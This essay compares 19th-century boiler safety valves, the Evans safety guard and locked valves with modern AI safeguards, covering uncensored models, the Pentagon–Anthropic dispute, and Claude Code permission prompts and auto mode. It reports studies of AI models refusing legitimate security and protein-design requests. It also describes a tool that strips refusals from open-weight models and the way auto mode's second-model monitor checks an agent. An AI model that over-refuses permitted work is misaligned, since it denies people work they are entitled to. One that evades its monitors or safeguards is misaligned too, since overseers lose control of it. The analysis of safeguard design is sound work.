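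A passenger who wanted a steamboat to race could die if its boiler exploded, but the company's customers don't bear the same risk. If someone uses an uncensored model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner bears the loss, and the seller has already collected its fee. 10a Labs found 77 public code repositories that used either Venice.ai's service or the commissioned model. They included general chatbots, coding assistants, security tools and at least one imitation of WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals.

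The seller also loses control of the product. Other people had repackaged the commissioned model 73 times on Hugging Face, so a penalty that made Venice.ai stop selling it would not remove those copies.

### Orders from above

The person who disables a safeguard isn't always the person who gains from disabling it. Fressoz cites an 1852 account by a steamboat mechanic who had obeyed his captain's orders to carry out manoeuvres he knew were dangerous. The mechanic thought that an engineman, on whom the passengers' lives depended, should have the right to refuse a reckless order and insist on repairs.

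This is one man's account, and he had an interest in blaming his captain. It is still useful because it describes a decision that the simple inequality does not describe correctly. The captain gained the time. The mechanic understood the danger better and stood closer to it, but his own B was only keeping his job. Fining the mechanic would not change the captain's calculation. In the worked example, the captain would still compare $2,000 with $500.

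Who took the blame after an explosion often depended on who investigated it. In France, government mining engineers were supposed to inspect the boilers in their districts, so an explosion could make them look careless. Fressoz found that their reports often blamed workers. British insurers told legislators about the injustices done to injured workers and stressed the owner's duty to maintain the boiler, because owners had more reason to buy insurance if the law held them responsible. The British approach put more of the loss on the people who decided how hard to run the boiler.

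An employee who removes a chatbot's filter because a manager wants to meet a launch date is in much the same position as the mechanic. A rule that punishes only the person who changed the setting will leave the manager unpunished.

### Objection to someone else's authority

Some people object to a safeguard mainly because of who controls it. In 1823 a French commission proposed a safety valve that workers could not reach, along with plates of fusible alloy that would melt if the boiler grew too hot. The commission assumed that workers caused most accidents. Fressoz writes that French enginemen regularly criticised the devices for taking away their control of their own machines.

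The enginemen were not against safety. Workers' newspapers called for stricter rules, harsher penalties for negligent employers, and more say for workers in how boilers were run. An engineman could reasonably argue that he knew his boiler better than an official who visited once a year, and that he had more to lose if it burst.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the free tool that made it much easier to remove refusals from open-weight models, makes a similar argument about authority. He told NPR that a "very small set of entities", meaning the big AI companies, now decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He also fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever. In Michigan Public's text of the interview, he compares AI to a search engine and treats criminal use as a consequence of models being tools.

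This argument is right that a few companies decide what most chatbots will discuss, and that no voter chose them. Unrestricted models also have legitimate uses, such as the cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks mentioned in the same article. But the comparison with the enginemen fails because the risk falls on different people. The enginemen wanted control of a machine that could kill them, so they had a strong reason to use that control carefully. Someone who downloads an altered model mostly puts other people at risk.

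People with this motive may also be hard to deter, because their gain isn't financial and a heavy penalty could strengthen their belief that the authorities have too much power. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available in case platforms such as Hugging Face remove altered models.

### Criminal intent

An engineman who overloaded a valve wanted steam, and an explosion would have ruined his plan, but some people who disable AI safeguards want to cause harm. For them, p is the chance that the crime succeeds rather than a small chance of an accident, and the victims' loss is part of what they hope to gain.

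There is little public evidence of this. NPR reported that somebody in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended Weidmann's tool to a user who wanted help with scam calls. Neither the unverified claim nor the recommendation shows that an altered model led to a completed crime.

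Only nine of the applications that 10a Labs counted were dedicated malware generators, although it classed a quarter of the total as explicitly malicious. Another 257 were cybersecurity tools, which both attackers and defenders can use.

Penalties for disabling a safeguard probably do little to deter people planning serious crimes. Someone planning a bombing already faces life in prison, so an extra fine for altering a model won't change the decision. A law against disabling safeguards could still help if it let investigators step in before the attack.

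### A customer strong enough to demand fewer limits

Most customers who dislike a supplier's limits have to accept them, evade them or go elsewhere. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, could also threaten the supplier. Its dispute with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began in autumn 2025.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts, which are not in dispute. The department had used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, since March 2025. The usage policy prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and agree to "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two.

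On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reported that Amodei called the threats "inherently contradictory", since one treated the company as a danger and the other as indispensable. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth designated it a risk under two separate laws.

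The department's main argument is about authority. Hegseth told Anthropic that its concerns were "understandable" but that no supplier could have a veto over the military. The department also said publicly that it did not intend to carry out mass surveillance or remove humans from targeting decisions. If so, the restrictions would have changed little in practice, but the department would still have had to accept a private company's judgement of where the limits lay.

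Anthropic did not object to military work in general. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the department used Claude extensively, including for intelligence analysis. The company argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI can do with data about Americans. It considered the department's compromise wording worthless because it would have let the military disregard the safeguards at will. Amodei also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

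This dispute concerned contract terms more than technical safeguards, though news reports often describe it as a fight over "guardrails". The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the usage policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model. The department also did not disable anything in the sense used here, because it asked the responsible company for permission, though it backed the request with threats.

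Technical refusals did cause trouble elsewhere in government. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic and its partners worked with the agency to adapt the model to its work. A customer who can get a safeguard adjusted by asking gains very little by disabling it.

The Pentagon case reverses the inequality because Hegseth's threat, unlike a fine for tampering, made it expensive to keep a safeguard. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. Its agreement with the department had been worth up to $200 million over two years.

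The courts have disagreed so far. In August 2026 the California court struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism, but accepted that the department may choose its own suppliers. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one on 25 September to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

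The two courts also drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully predict what an AI model will do. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that, at the hearing in May, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao suggested this unpredictability, together with the government's distrust of the company, could justify treating Claude as a risk. The California court noted that the government had conceded Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other model. Katsas's worry has some basis, since a trained refusal could interrupt a task at a bad moment, but deleting two clauses from a contract would not remove that risk because it comes from the model's training.

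On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. The company argues that the ruling exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

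## Safeguards that interrupt legitimate work

People also disable safeguards that keep interrupting them for no good reason. A safeguard gives a false alarm when it acts but the danger it guards against is absent, as when a chatbot refuses a harmless question. A boiler valve that opens at the correct pressure is not giving a false alarm, even if the captain wants more steam. Better design can reduce false alarms, but it won't satisfy a captain who wants to exceed the limit. In practice, it is hard to tell whether people object to false alarms or to the limit itself, because anyone who has disabled a safeguard has a motive to call it faulty.

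### Why most alarms can be false

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports error rates for a safeguard in which a second AI model checks a coding agent's riskier actions before the agent carries them out. In tests, the check blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Among 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous, and the check blocks 83 of them. It also blocks 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless actions, or about 400. The check judges 99.6% of all actions correctly, yet only 83 of its 483 blocks, or 17%, are justified. The general formula is:

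share of blocks that are justified = d(1 − m) ÷ [d(1 − m) + (1 − d)f]

Here d is the share of actions that are dangerous, m is the share of dangerous actions that the check misses, and f is the share of harmless actions that it blocks.

| Version of the check | Dangerous actions | Justified blocks per 100,000 actions | False alarms per 100,000 actions | Share of blocks that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
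| Full check | 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 68% |
| Full check | 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17% |
| Full check | 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2% |
| First stage only | 1 in 1,000 | 93 | 8,492 | 1% |

The last row shows why Anthropic uses two stages. The first is a quick filter that misses only 6.6% of dangerous actions but blocks 8.5% of harmless ones. The second checks the flagged actions more carefully. The shares of dangerous actions in the table are invented, and the miss rates come from only 52 real cases.

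A safeguard can be worth having even if most of its alarms are false. If a false alarm costs $5 of somebody's time and a dangerous action costs $10,000, the full check in the second row wastes $2,000 of time and prevents $830,000 of damage. But the user sees five false alarms for every real one, and may never learn what damage the real one prevented.

### The Best Friend of Charleston

The best-known story of someone disabling a safeguard because it was a nuisance concerns the *Best Friend of Charleston*, a locomotive that exploded in South Carolina on 17 June 1831, killing its fireman. Linda Hall Library's *Best Friend of Charleston* repeats the tradition, with the caveat "it is said", that he had weighted down the safety valve because the escaping steam annoyed him.

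Good early evidence supports the part about the valve. Brown's *Explosion of "Best Friend"*, a chapter from a history of early American locomotives, reprints a Charleston newspaper report from the day after the accident. The newspaper blamed the fireman for holding the valve down while the engineer, Nicholas Darrell, was helping arrange lumber cars. It reported no deaths and gave no motive beyond negligence.

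The detail about the noise comes from a letter Darrell wrote to Brown in 1869, 38 years after the explosion and "from memory alone". He recalled that the fireman, annoyed by the sound of the steam, had fastened down the lever and sat on it, and had later died of his injuries. Darrell was in charge of the engine and had a reason to blame somebody else. He was also busy with the cars, so he may not have seen what happened. According to South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Best Friend of Charleston*, the fireman was a slave. None of these accounts gives the fireman's name or his version of events. The fireman probably held the valve down, but we can't be confident why.

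If the noise was the reason, it was not a false alarm. The valve was working correctly, releasing steam that the engine could not use while standing still. A newspaper report quoted in Brown's *Second American Locomotive* noted that only the engineer could reach the safety valve on the railroad's next engine. This kept the fireman away from the valve but did not make the steam any quieter.

### How the Evans safety guard worked

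The dispute over the Evans safety guard is much better documented. Cadwallader Evans, a Pittsburgh inventor, began selling this device for steamboat boilers in about 1840. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) reconstructs the guard's history, largely from letters in the US Treasury's files. The engineers were the men who ran the steamboats' engines and boilers.

An ordinary safety valve responds only to pressure, but a boiler can be in danger at normal pressure. In a typical steamboat boiler, hot gases from the fire passed through flues, large iron pipes surrounded by water. If the water level fell below the top of a flue, the bare metal overheated and the flue could collapse. Evans therefore wanted a device that reacted to heat.

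His 1850 model had a closed tube that reached down into the boiler and rested on a flue. A cup at the bottom held a fusible alloy, a mixture of metals that melts at a chosen temperature. The solid alloy gripped a small paddle on the end of a stem. When the flue grew too hot, the alloy melted and freed the paddle. The stem then turned and released a weight, which opened a valve and let out the steam. The alloy stayed in the cup, so the engineer could reset the guard once the metal hardened.

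The tube kept the steam from pressing on the alloy, because under pressure the metals with lower melting points separated out and left mostly lead, which doesn't melt below 600 °F. Evans charged $75 for his most advanced guard in the 1840s, but most buyers chose a $20 version that sounded an alarm without releasing the steam.

Engineers were disabling the guards within a few years. When the steamboat *West Wind* left St Louis in 1842, its guard went off four or five times. The engineer reset it each time until he grew tired of this and fastened down the lever, and a flue collapsed. The collapse suggests that at least some of the alarms were real. The story comes from an 1852 letter, apparently by Thomas Haldeman, a steamboat captain who campaigned for the guard. Other engineers tampered with their guards too. In 1850 a Pittsburgh newspaper praised the guard, except when somebody had "chained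 down, or plugged up" the device. A New Orleans inspector revoked twelve engineers' licences in about a year, mostly for overloading safety valves or fastening down guards and similar devices.

### From 135 boats to several hundred

About 135 boats carried the guard just before Congress passed the Steamboat Act of 1852, which required fusible alloy on high-pressure boilers. Two years later the federal supervising inspectors prohibited any arrangement that exposed the alloy to steam pressure, which in practice favoured Evans's design. Bernhardt estimates that 300 to 400 boats had guards by 1856, about half on the western rivers. He bases this on alloy shipments, which are indirect evidence that boats carried guards and don't show whether engineers left them working.

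The Treasury was promoting a device that depended on an alloy it could not make reliably. Evans had kept his recipe secret, and he died in 1854 after the Treasury refused to pay him $1,500 a year to supply the alloy. His widow, Jane, knew the recipe and offered to supply the alloy, but the Treasury preferred to have James Booth, a chemist at the US Mint, make it. Booth tried to work out the recipe himself, which was difficult because most alloys soften gradually instead of melting at a single temperature. He found that a mixture of seven parts tin to four parts lead melted fairly sharply. But boilers at higher pressures needed alloys with higher melting points, and some of these softened over a range of 65 °F, which corresponded to a difference of 100 psi in the boiler. Booth thought this made such alloys "absolutely valueless".

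Bernhardt lists six reasons why engineers rejected the guard:

1. The models of the early 1840s had given it a bad name.
2. It went off constantly, or might not go off at all.
3. Engineers were satisfied with the safety valves and gauges they already had.
4. Boat owners, who had a strong influence on them, resented the expense.
5. They feared that Evans's patent would give him a monopoly.
6. A guard that worked by itself lowered the skill needed to run a boiler, and might lower wages too.

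Only the first two concern how well the guard worked, so a perfect alloy would not have ended the opposition. In 1854 the St Louis engineers' association, which spoke for 280 members, made both kinds of argument. It used chemistry to argue that nobody could yet make a dependable alloy, and it said that engineers now had to pass strict examinations and no longer needed a machine to watch over them.

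### An unreliable device or an unwelcome one

James McCord, a local boiler inspector in St Louis, thought the guard didn't work. He had reports from about 80 boats, and in every case the alloy had melted 10 to 30 psi away from the correct pressure. He asked his superiors to suspend the requirement. He believed safety depended on sound boilers, enough safety valves, a visible steam gauge and a sober, competent engineer.

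William Gouge, the Treasury official who ran the programme, drafted a reply of about 6,000 words in November 1856. He argued that McCord had misunderstood the device, because the alloy was meant to measure heat, not pressure. Haldeman had seen the same kind of guard go off at 150 psi with plenty of water in the boiler, and at no more than 50 psi when the water had sunk below the flues. Gouge thought the guard was supposed to vary in this way.

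He was right about the purpose, but his argument doesn't explain McCord's figures. When a boiler has enough water, steam at a given pressure has a definite temperature, so a good alloy should melt at nearly the same pressure every time. Gouge's explanation holds only if most of the 80 boats were short of water or had overheated steam. His own draft described tests aboard the steamboat *Reindeer* in which the high-pressure alloys melted at temperatures at least 10 or 15 °F too high. By modern steam tables, that is an error of roughly 20 to 30 psi, close to what McCord had reported.

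A guard whose alloy melts at too high a temperature gives its warning late or not at all. Engineers complained more often that guards went off well below the certified pressure. Bernhardt suspects that some boats had these false alarms because they used alloy made for weaker boilers, as Booth could not make a good one for higher pressures.

Gouge also gave a simpler explanation, which was that the guard annoyed engineers because it let off steam when they wanted to show off their speed past a town or "beat a rival boat in a race". He was a Washington official and former economic historian, not a river man, but the explosion of the *Princess* in Louisiana in 1859 gives his view some support. Scores of people died, although the boat carried approved guards. A grand jury blamed low water and found that the second engineer was known for running at high pressure. It also found that the guards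 had gone off on him twice before, and those alarms were probably real.

Both explanations can be true, because careful engineers had a reason to fasten down a guard that was often wrong, and racing engineers could use its errors as an excuse. McCord has the better evidence about the alloy, including tests by the government's own experts. The records can't show how many engineers would have left an accurate guard alone, because the Treasury's alloy was unreliable at high pressures and Booth came to doubt that Evans's had been any better.

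Some of the officials responsible for enforcing the rule had also lost faith in the guard. In 1859 an engineer swore that Charles Ross, the supervising inspector at St Louis, had told him to "pour the damned thing full of lead", which would have stopped it from going off until the boiler was dangerously hot. Ross denied this, and his accuser had a grudge, because Ross had recently barred another engineer from the same boat. But Ross admitted he thought the guards were useless and wanted to abolish them. Howell Cobb, the Treasury Secretary, warned the supervising inspectors that they had no power to set aside an act of Congress.

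Engineers had abandoned the guards by the early 1860s, and an 1871 law allowed plain tin plugs instead. Pure tin has a sharp melting point of about 450 °F, well above the temperature of the steam in these boilers, so a tin plug stays solid as long as water covers it and should give few false alarms.

### The emergency brakes on Uber's test car

A company may also switch off a safeguard because it expects the safeguard to interfere with its own system. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever Uber's own computer was driving. Uber considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies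 and the brakes were not designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's when they conflicted.

Uber also worried that its own software would brake hard for hazards that did not exist, so it made the software wait one second after detecting an emergency before acting. Uber relied on the person in the driver's seat to step in, but she had been looking at her phone. The agency named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system switched on, and the car avoided the collision in 17.

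This is a good example of a legitimate technical complaint leading to a bad decision, though it was not strictly tampering, because Uber was responsible for the safety of its test car. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and kept the Volvo's emergency braking on, which shows that the conflict could have been fixed.

### Refusals of harmless requests

Over-refusal, a model's refusal of a harmless or legitimate request, is the most familiar false alarm in AI. It is a particular problem in computer security because defenders and attackers use much the same vocabulary. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 requests from an American competition in which student teams defend computer systems against professional hackers. All the requests were legitimate, so every refusal was a false alarm.

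Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall, counting vague or evasive answers as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (closing a computer's weak points) and 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software, but none of the requests to read activity logs. Newer models may behave differently.

The models refused 21.8% of requests in which students mentioned authorisation and 11.6% of those in which they did not. The students who mentioned it might have been asking for riskier things, so Campbell and colleagues reworded refused requests to leave out the authorisation, and the refusal rate for that group of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop could be chance, because a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. The rest is probably because people who jailbreak models often claim authorisation falsely. Honest users then learn to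 leave out information that ought to help them.

Newer models differ widely in what they refuse. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests about designing proteins. The requests came in sets of three, with the same task but a different target each time. For example, one set asked for a protein that would bind to a human protein, then to one from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin. Outright refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across the models.

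Weidener and colleagues also scored how well each model distinguished the riskiest requests from the harmless ones. Grok 4.20 scored highest, although six other models refused more often. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions. It refused no more of the riskiest requests than they did, so it must have refused more of the safer ones. Even the "riskiest" label is debatable, because a protein that binds to a toxin could be the start of a treatment.

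Of the outright refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusals came from standard templates in the company's service rather than from the model weighing each case. If so, the company could correct many of the mistaken refusals without retraining the model.

Neither study tracked whether users gave up, reworded the request or switched to an uncensored model. Michigan Public mentions complaints about refusals of harmless requests and legitimate uses for altered models, but doesn't show that the refusals led people to use altered models.

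### Permission prompts that people stop reading

There is better evidence on how people respond to permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of them. Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high approval rate is not bad in itself. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval, which suggests that they pay more attention when the answer matters to them.

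Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips all permission checks. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some kinds of command run without a prompt. Many of these rules are so broad that they allow almost anything. As with UpGuard's data, the figures don't show how many of these users were breaking their employers' rules. At one company described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, engineers "hated babysitting approval prompts", but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow.

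Anthropic also tested whether people notice a dangerous command when they leave the prompts on. It hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore made them less likely to notice the danger, but most missed it even when they were fresh.

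The testers had no code of their own at stake, so people working on real projects may be more careful. Anthropic also had a product to promote, because the study compared the testers with auto mode, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, if the true figure for human reviewers is close to 13.6%, someone who turns the prompts off loses much less protection than the prompts appear to offer.

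### Permission to relax a safeguard

One remedy is to let people relax a safeguard officially, so they have less reason to disable it. The simplest way is to make it adjustable. Microsoft's Azure cloud service, for example, has let business customers make the filters on OpenAI's models stricter or looser within limits, but has required them to apply for approval to switch the filters off.

Vetted access applies the same idea to people. A developer checks who somebody is and what work they do, then gives them a model that refuses less. OpenAI began one such scheme for security professionals, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Vetting avoids the problem the students ran into, because the developer verifies the claim of authorisation outside the conversation.

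The base-rate calculation shows why vetting can help. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a filter blocks 90% of harmful security requests and 10% of legitimate ones. If 50 in every 1,000 requests from the public are harmful, the filter blocks 45 of them and 95 legitimate requests. If only one in 1,000 requests from vetted professionals is harmful, the same filter blocks about 100 legitimate requests and, on average, less than one harmful request. The argument fails if the vetting is poor or criminals can buy stolen accounts.

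Auto mode takes a third approach and asks the user less often. Harmless actions such as reading files go ahead without a check, as do edits inside the project's folder, which are easy to undo. The second AI model checks the rest. It sees the user's instructions and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. A typical false alarm therefore disrupts work much less than it did on the *West Wind*, where the engineer had to reset his guard every time. A programmer may not notice that the agent had to try again.

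### Whether permission reduces disabling

There is little evidence that any of these schemes reduces unauthorised disabling. The closest is an example from Anthropic, which says the company Gusto adopted auto mode because tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic doesn't say how many engineers bypassed them before or after the change.

Anthropic should be able to test this properly by comparing the share of sessions that skip all checks before and after each stage of auto mode's release. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates the first release, a preview for one type of plan, to 24 March and the general release to 10 July. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August. Anthropic would also need to compare the damage done, because auto mode itself removes most human approvals. A fall in bypassing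 would mean little if the new check missed just as much harm.

The existing figures on damage are encouraging but weak. In Anthropic's analysis of sessions that its safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may well have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which could explain part of the gap.

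The steamboat records suggest that when officials refuse to relax a rule few people support, inspectors may not enforce it fully. In May 1854 Davis Embree, then the supervising inspector at St Louis, asked whether local inspectors could suspend the alloy requirement until Congress changed the law. He got no answer. A year later Jane Evans, who had taken over her husband's business, complained that inspectors in Pittsburgh and St Louis were certifying boats that did not have the alloy properly fitted. She was losing sales, so she had a reason to exaggerate, but other letters also describe lax enforcement at St Louis. An official suspension would at least have shown the Treasury which boats were running without guards.

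The main objection to letting users relax safeguards is that the permissions spread to more commands and more users. Programmers write a rule to avoid one annoying prompt, and the rule then allows commands they have never considered. The share of Claude Code users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode partly counters this by ignoring the broadest rules while it is on, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

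Auto mode has spread in much the same way. Anthropic originally intended it for people who were already skipping the prompts, and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble. It warned that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviewed every action. Within months it was the default for most individual and team customers. The tester study suggests that careful reviewers are rare, which gives Anthropic a reasonable defence. But those reviewers now have to change a setting to keep the protection they had, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

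## Safeguards built to resist tampering

An official way to relax a safeguard won't satisfy someone who wants more than any official would allow, so designers can also make the safeguard harder to disable. They may hope to make tampering impossible, laborious, or visible afterwards. A locked cage over a valve should make overloading impossible for anyone without the key. A valve that takes 500 lb of iron to overload, instead of 50 lb, makes tampering laborious. A lead seal is easy to break, but the broken seal shows an inspector that somebody has interfered.

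Cost and visibility change different parts of the inequality set out earlier. Let C be the cost of disabling the safeguard, in money or effort. Disabling then pays only when:

B > C + p·s·L + q·F

In the worked example, the decider gained $1,500 before any penalty, so a design that adds more than $1,500 to C is enough to deter tampering without one. A seal adds almost nothing to C but raises q, the chance of catching the decider, so it works only if inspectors check it and the penalty is large enough to deter the decider.

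### The French rules of 1823 and 1828

In 1817 a committee appointed by Philadelphia's city council recommended that steamboats carry two safety valves and keep one of them locked, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. Six years later France made a locked valve compulsory. The *Ordonnance royale concernant les machines à vapeur à haute pression* of 29 October 1823 applied to engines whose steam pressure exceeded two atmospheres. It required each boiler to have two safety valves of the same size and load, each large enough to release the steam on its own. The worker who tended the boiler controlled one valve, while the other was kept out of his reach under a locked metal grille, and the head of the establishment held the key.

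In case both valves failed, the ordinance also required two plates of fusible alloy that would melt and release the steam. One had to melt at 10 °C above the steam's temperature at the boiler's working pressure. The other, twice as wide and under the same grille, had to melt at 20 °C above it. In a boiler working at five atmospheres, where steam is at about 152 °C, the plates would give way at about 6.5 and 8.3 atmospheres, by modern steam tables. The boiler had to pass a test at five times its working pressure, in this case 25 atmospheres, so the plates would release the steam well below the test pressure even if somebody had wedged both valves shut.

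Government mining engineers supervised the tests. They stamped the permitted pressure on the boiler and the melting temperature on each plate, and had to visit at least once a year. The stamp let an inspector spot a wrong plate, though it could not prevent anyone from fitting one. The *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823* restated that nobody could sell a high-pressure boiler without the valves, the plates and the stamp, so the protection was in place before the boiler reached a factory. The rules of 1828 went further and, as Fressoz explains, used the boiler's diameter and working pressure to calculate the plates' melting point and the valves' diameter.

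The plates also gave owners a reason to look after their valves. According to an official instruction issued with the ordinance, if a valve grew stiff, the steam would get hotter until it melted the plates. Work would then stop until the owner obtained new ones.

The lock kept the worker from overloading the second valve, but the owner, who gained most from extra steam, held the key. The government knew that owners were part of the problem. The same instruction said that only ignorance of the danger could excuse an owner for ordering extra weights, or a worker for adding them.

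### The Mulhouse objection

The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, an influential association of industrialists, refused to apply the 1828 rules strictly. According to Fressoz, it thought the locked valve was dangerous because nobody could check whether the disc had stuck to its seat.

This was a serious objection, because the official instruction told workers to lift the lever from time to time to make sure the valve was free, and said that valves needed regrinding very often. Watching the locked valve in use would not have helped much. Both valves carried the same load, so if the free one opened first and released the steam, the locked one would stay shut whether it was sound or stuck. To address this, the instruction said the owner should visit the locked valve every day, which relied on the owner being conscientious.

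Even so, a locked valve that sometimes sticks can be worth adding. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers disable the valve they can reach on 10% of boilers, and that 20% of locked valves are stuck. If the two faults are unrelated, both valves fail on 2% of boilers. If workers could reach both valves, a worker who disabled one would probably disable the other too, and both would fail on nearly 10%. The objection is stronger if a boiler relies on the locked valve alone, or if the two faults tend to occur on the same boilers, as they would under an owner who neither supervises the worker nor tests the locked valve.

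Another solution is to let operators interfere with the valve but require them to report it. According to a section heading in an 1866 New Zealand act on steam vessels (New Zealand Legislation), an engineer may interfere with the safety valves "when necessary" but must report it to an inspector or surveyor. This rule aims to make interference visible rather than impossible, but it depends on the engineer's honesty.

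No good evidence shows whether the French rules reduced tampering. France had only about 200 steam engines at the start of the 1820s, and their boilers had not yet caused an accident, so there is no earlier period to compare. Fressoz gives explosion rates for later decades, but doesn't count overloaded valves. In the 1860s, France and Britain each had about six explosions a year per 10,000 boilers, although British law did not require locked valves on factory boilers. The similar rates don't show that the locks failed, because over-pressure caused only 12% of the British explosions with a known cause in Marten's later figures. Even a perfect lock would have made little difference to the total.

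French accident reports are an unreliable guide too. Fressoz (2014) argues in *L'émergence de la norme technique de sécurité en France vers 1820* that official certification led investigators to look for causes among the workers, because a boiler that met the standard was supposed to be unable to cause an accident by itself. Investigators who reasoned this way would have blamed carelessness or tampering even where there was none.

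### Locked valves on steamboats

British politicians debated the same device in July 1851, when an MP named Muntz wanted every steamboat boiler to have a safety valve that the engineer could not control. He had been pressing for this change for ten years. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he said it was well known that the valves of a vessel called the *Cricket* had stayed tied down for seven days in a row.

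Labouchere, the minister responsible, agreed that boats should have two valves but did not want Parliament to start prescribing machinery. Another MP, Locke, accepted that an extra valve could do no harm by itself but feared that such rules would lead people to think they were no longer responsible for safety. This is a version of moral hazard, since an engineer who trusts the locked valve may take less care with his own. The Commons committee approved Muntz's clause by 37 votes to 13. Neither side gave figures on how often engineers tied valves down.

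Section 9 of the US Steamboat Act of 1852 allowed inspectors to take one valve "wholly from the control" of everyone navigating the boat if they thought safety required it. This was stricter than the French rule, which left the key with the person in charge, because it covered the captain as well as the engineer. But the locked valve was optional, and the section did not say who should keep the key.

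The inspection certificate had to record how many valves the crew still controlled, whether the inspectors had taken one out of the crew's control, and how they had secured it. A later inspector could therefore check the valve against its description. Certificates could also show how many boats had a locked valve, but not whether crews tampered with it.

By the 1870s federal law also required an instrument to catch crews who exceeded the pressure limit. Section 4418 of *Regulation of Steam-Vessels*, a title of the federal statutes, made inspectors check that each boat had "steam-registers" that recorded every excess of pressure and the highest pressure reached. A register has an advantage over a lock because it records excess pressure no matter how the crew caused it. But the record doesn't show whether a valve was overloaded or stuck, and it is useful only if the crew can't alter it.

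### Ramsbottom's twin valve

John Ramsbottom, an engineer at the Crewe railway works, designed a safety valve that made the usual method of tampering backfire. *On an Improved Safety Valve* (Ramsbottom, 1856) describes two valves on top of two short pillars, with a bar resting across both. A strong spring pulls the bar down at its midpoint, so each valve carries half the load. One end of the bar extends past its valve to form a handle, which the engineman can use to check that the valves move freely.

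Adding weight to the end of an ordinary valve's lever holds the valve shut more firmly. Ramsbottom's design has two valves held down by one bar, and a weight on the bar's handle tips it like a seesaw. This presses harder on the nearer valve but lifts some of the load off the farther one, which then opens early.

Suppose each valve has an area of 5 square inches, the valves are 10 inches apart, and the spring pulls with 1,000 lb, so each valve carries 500 lb and opens at 100 psi. Someone then hangs 50 lb on the handle, 20 inches beyond the nearer valve. The farther valve loses 50 × 20 ÷ 10 = 100 lb of load, so it opens at 80 psi.

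| Position of the 50 lb weight | Nearer valve opens at | Farther valve opens at | Steam starts to escape at |
|---|---|---|---|
| No weight | 100 psi | 100 psi | 100 psi |
| On the handle | 130 psi | 80 psi | 80 psi |
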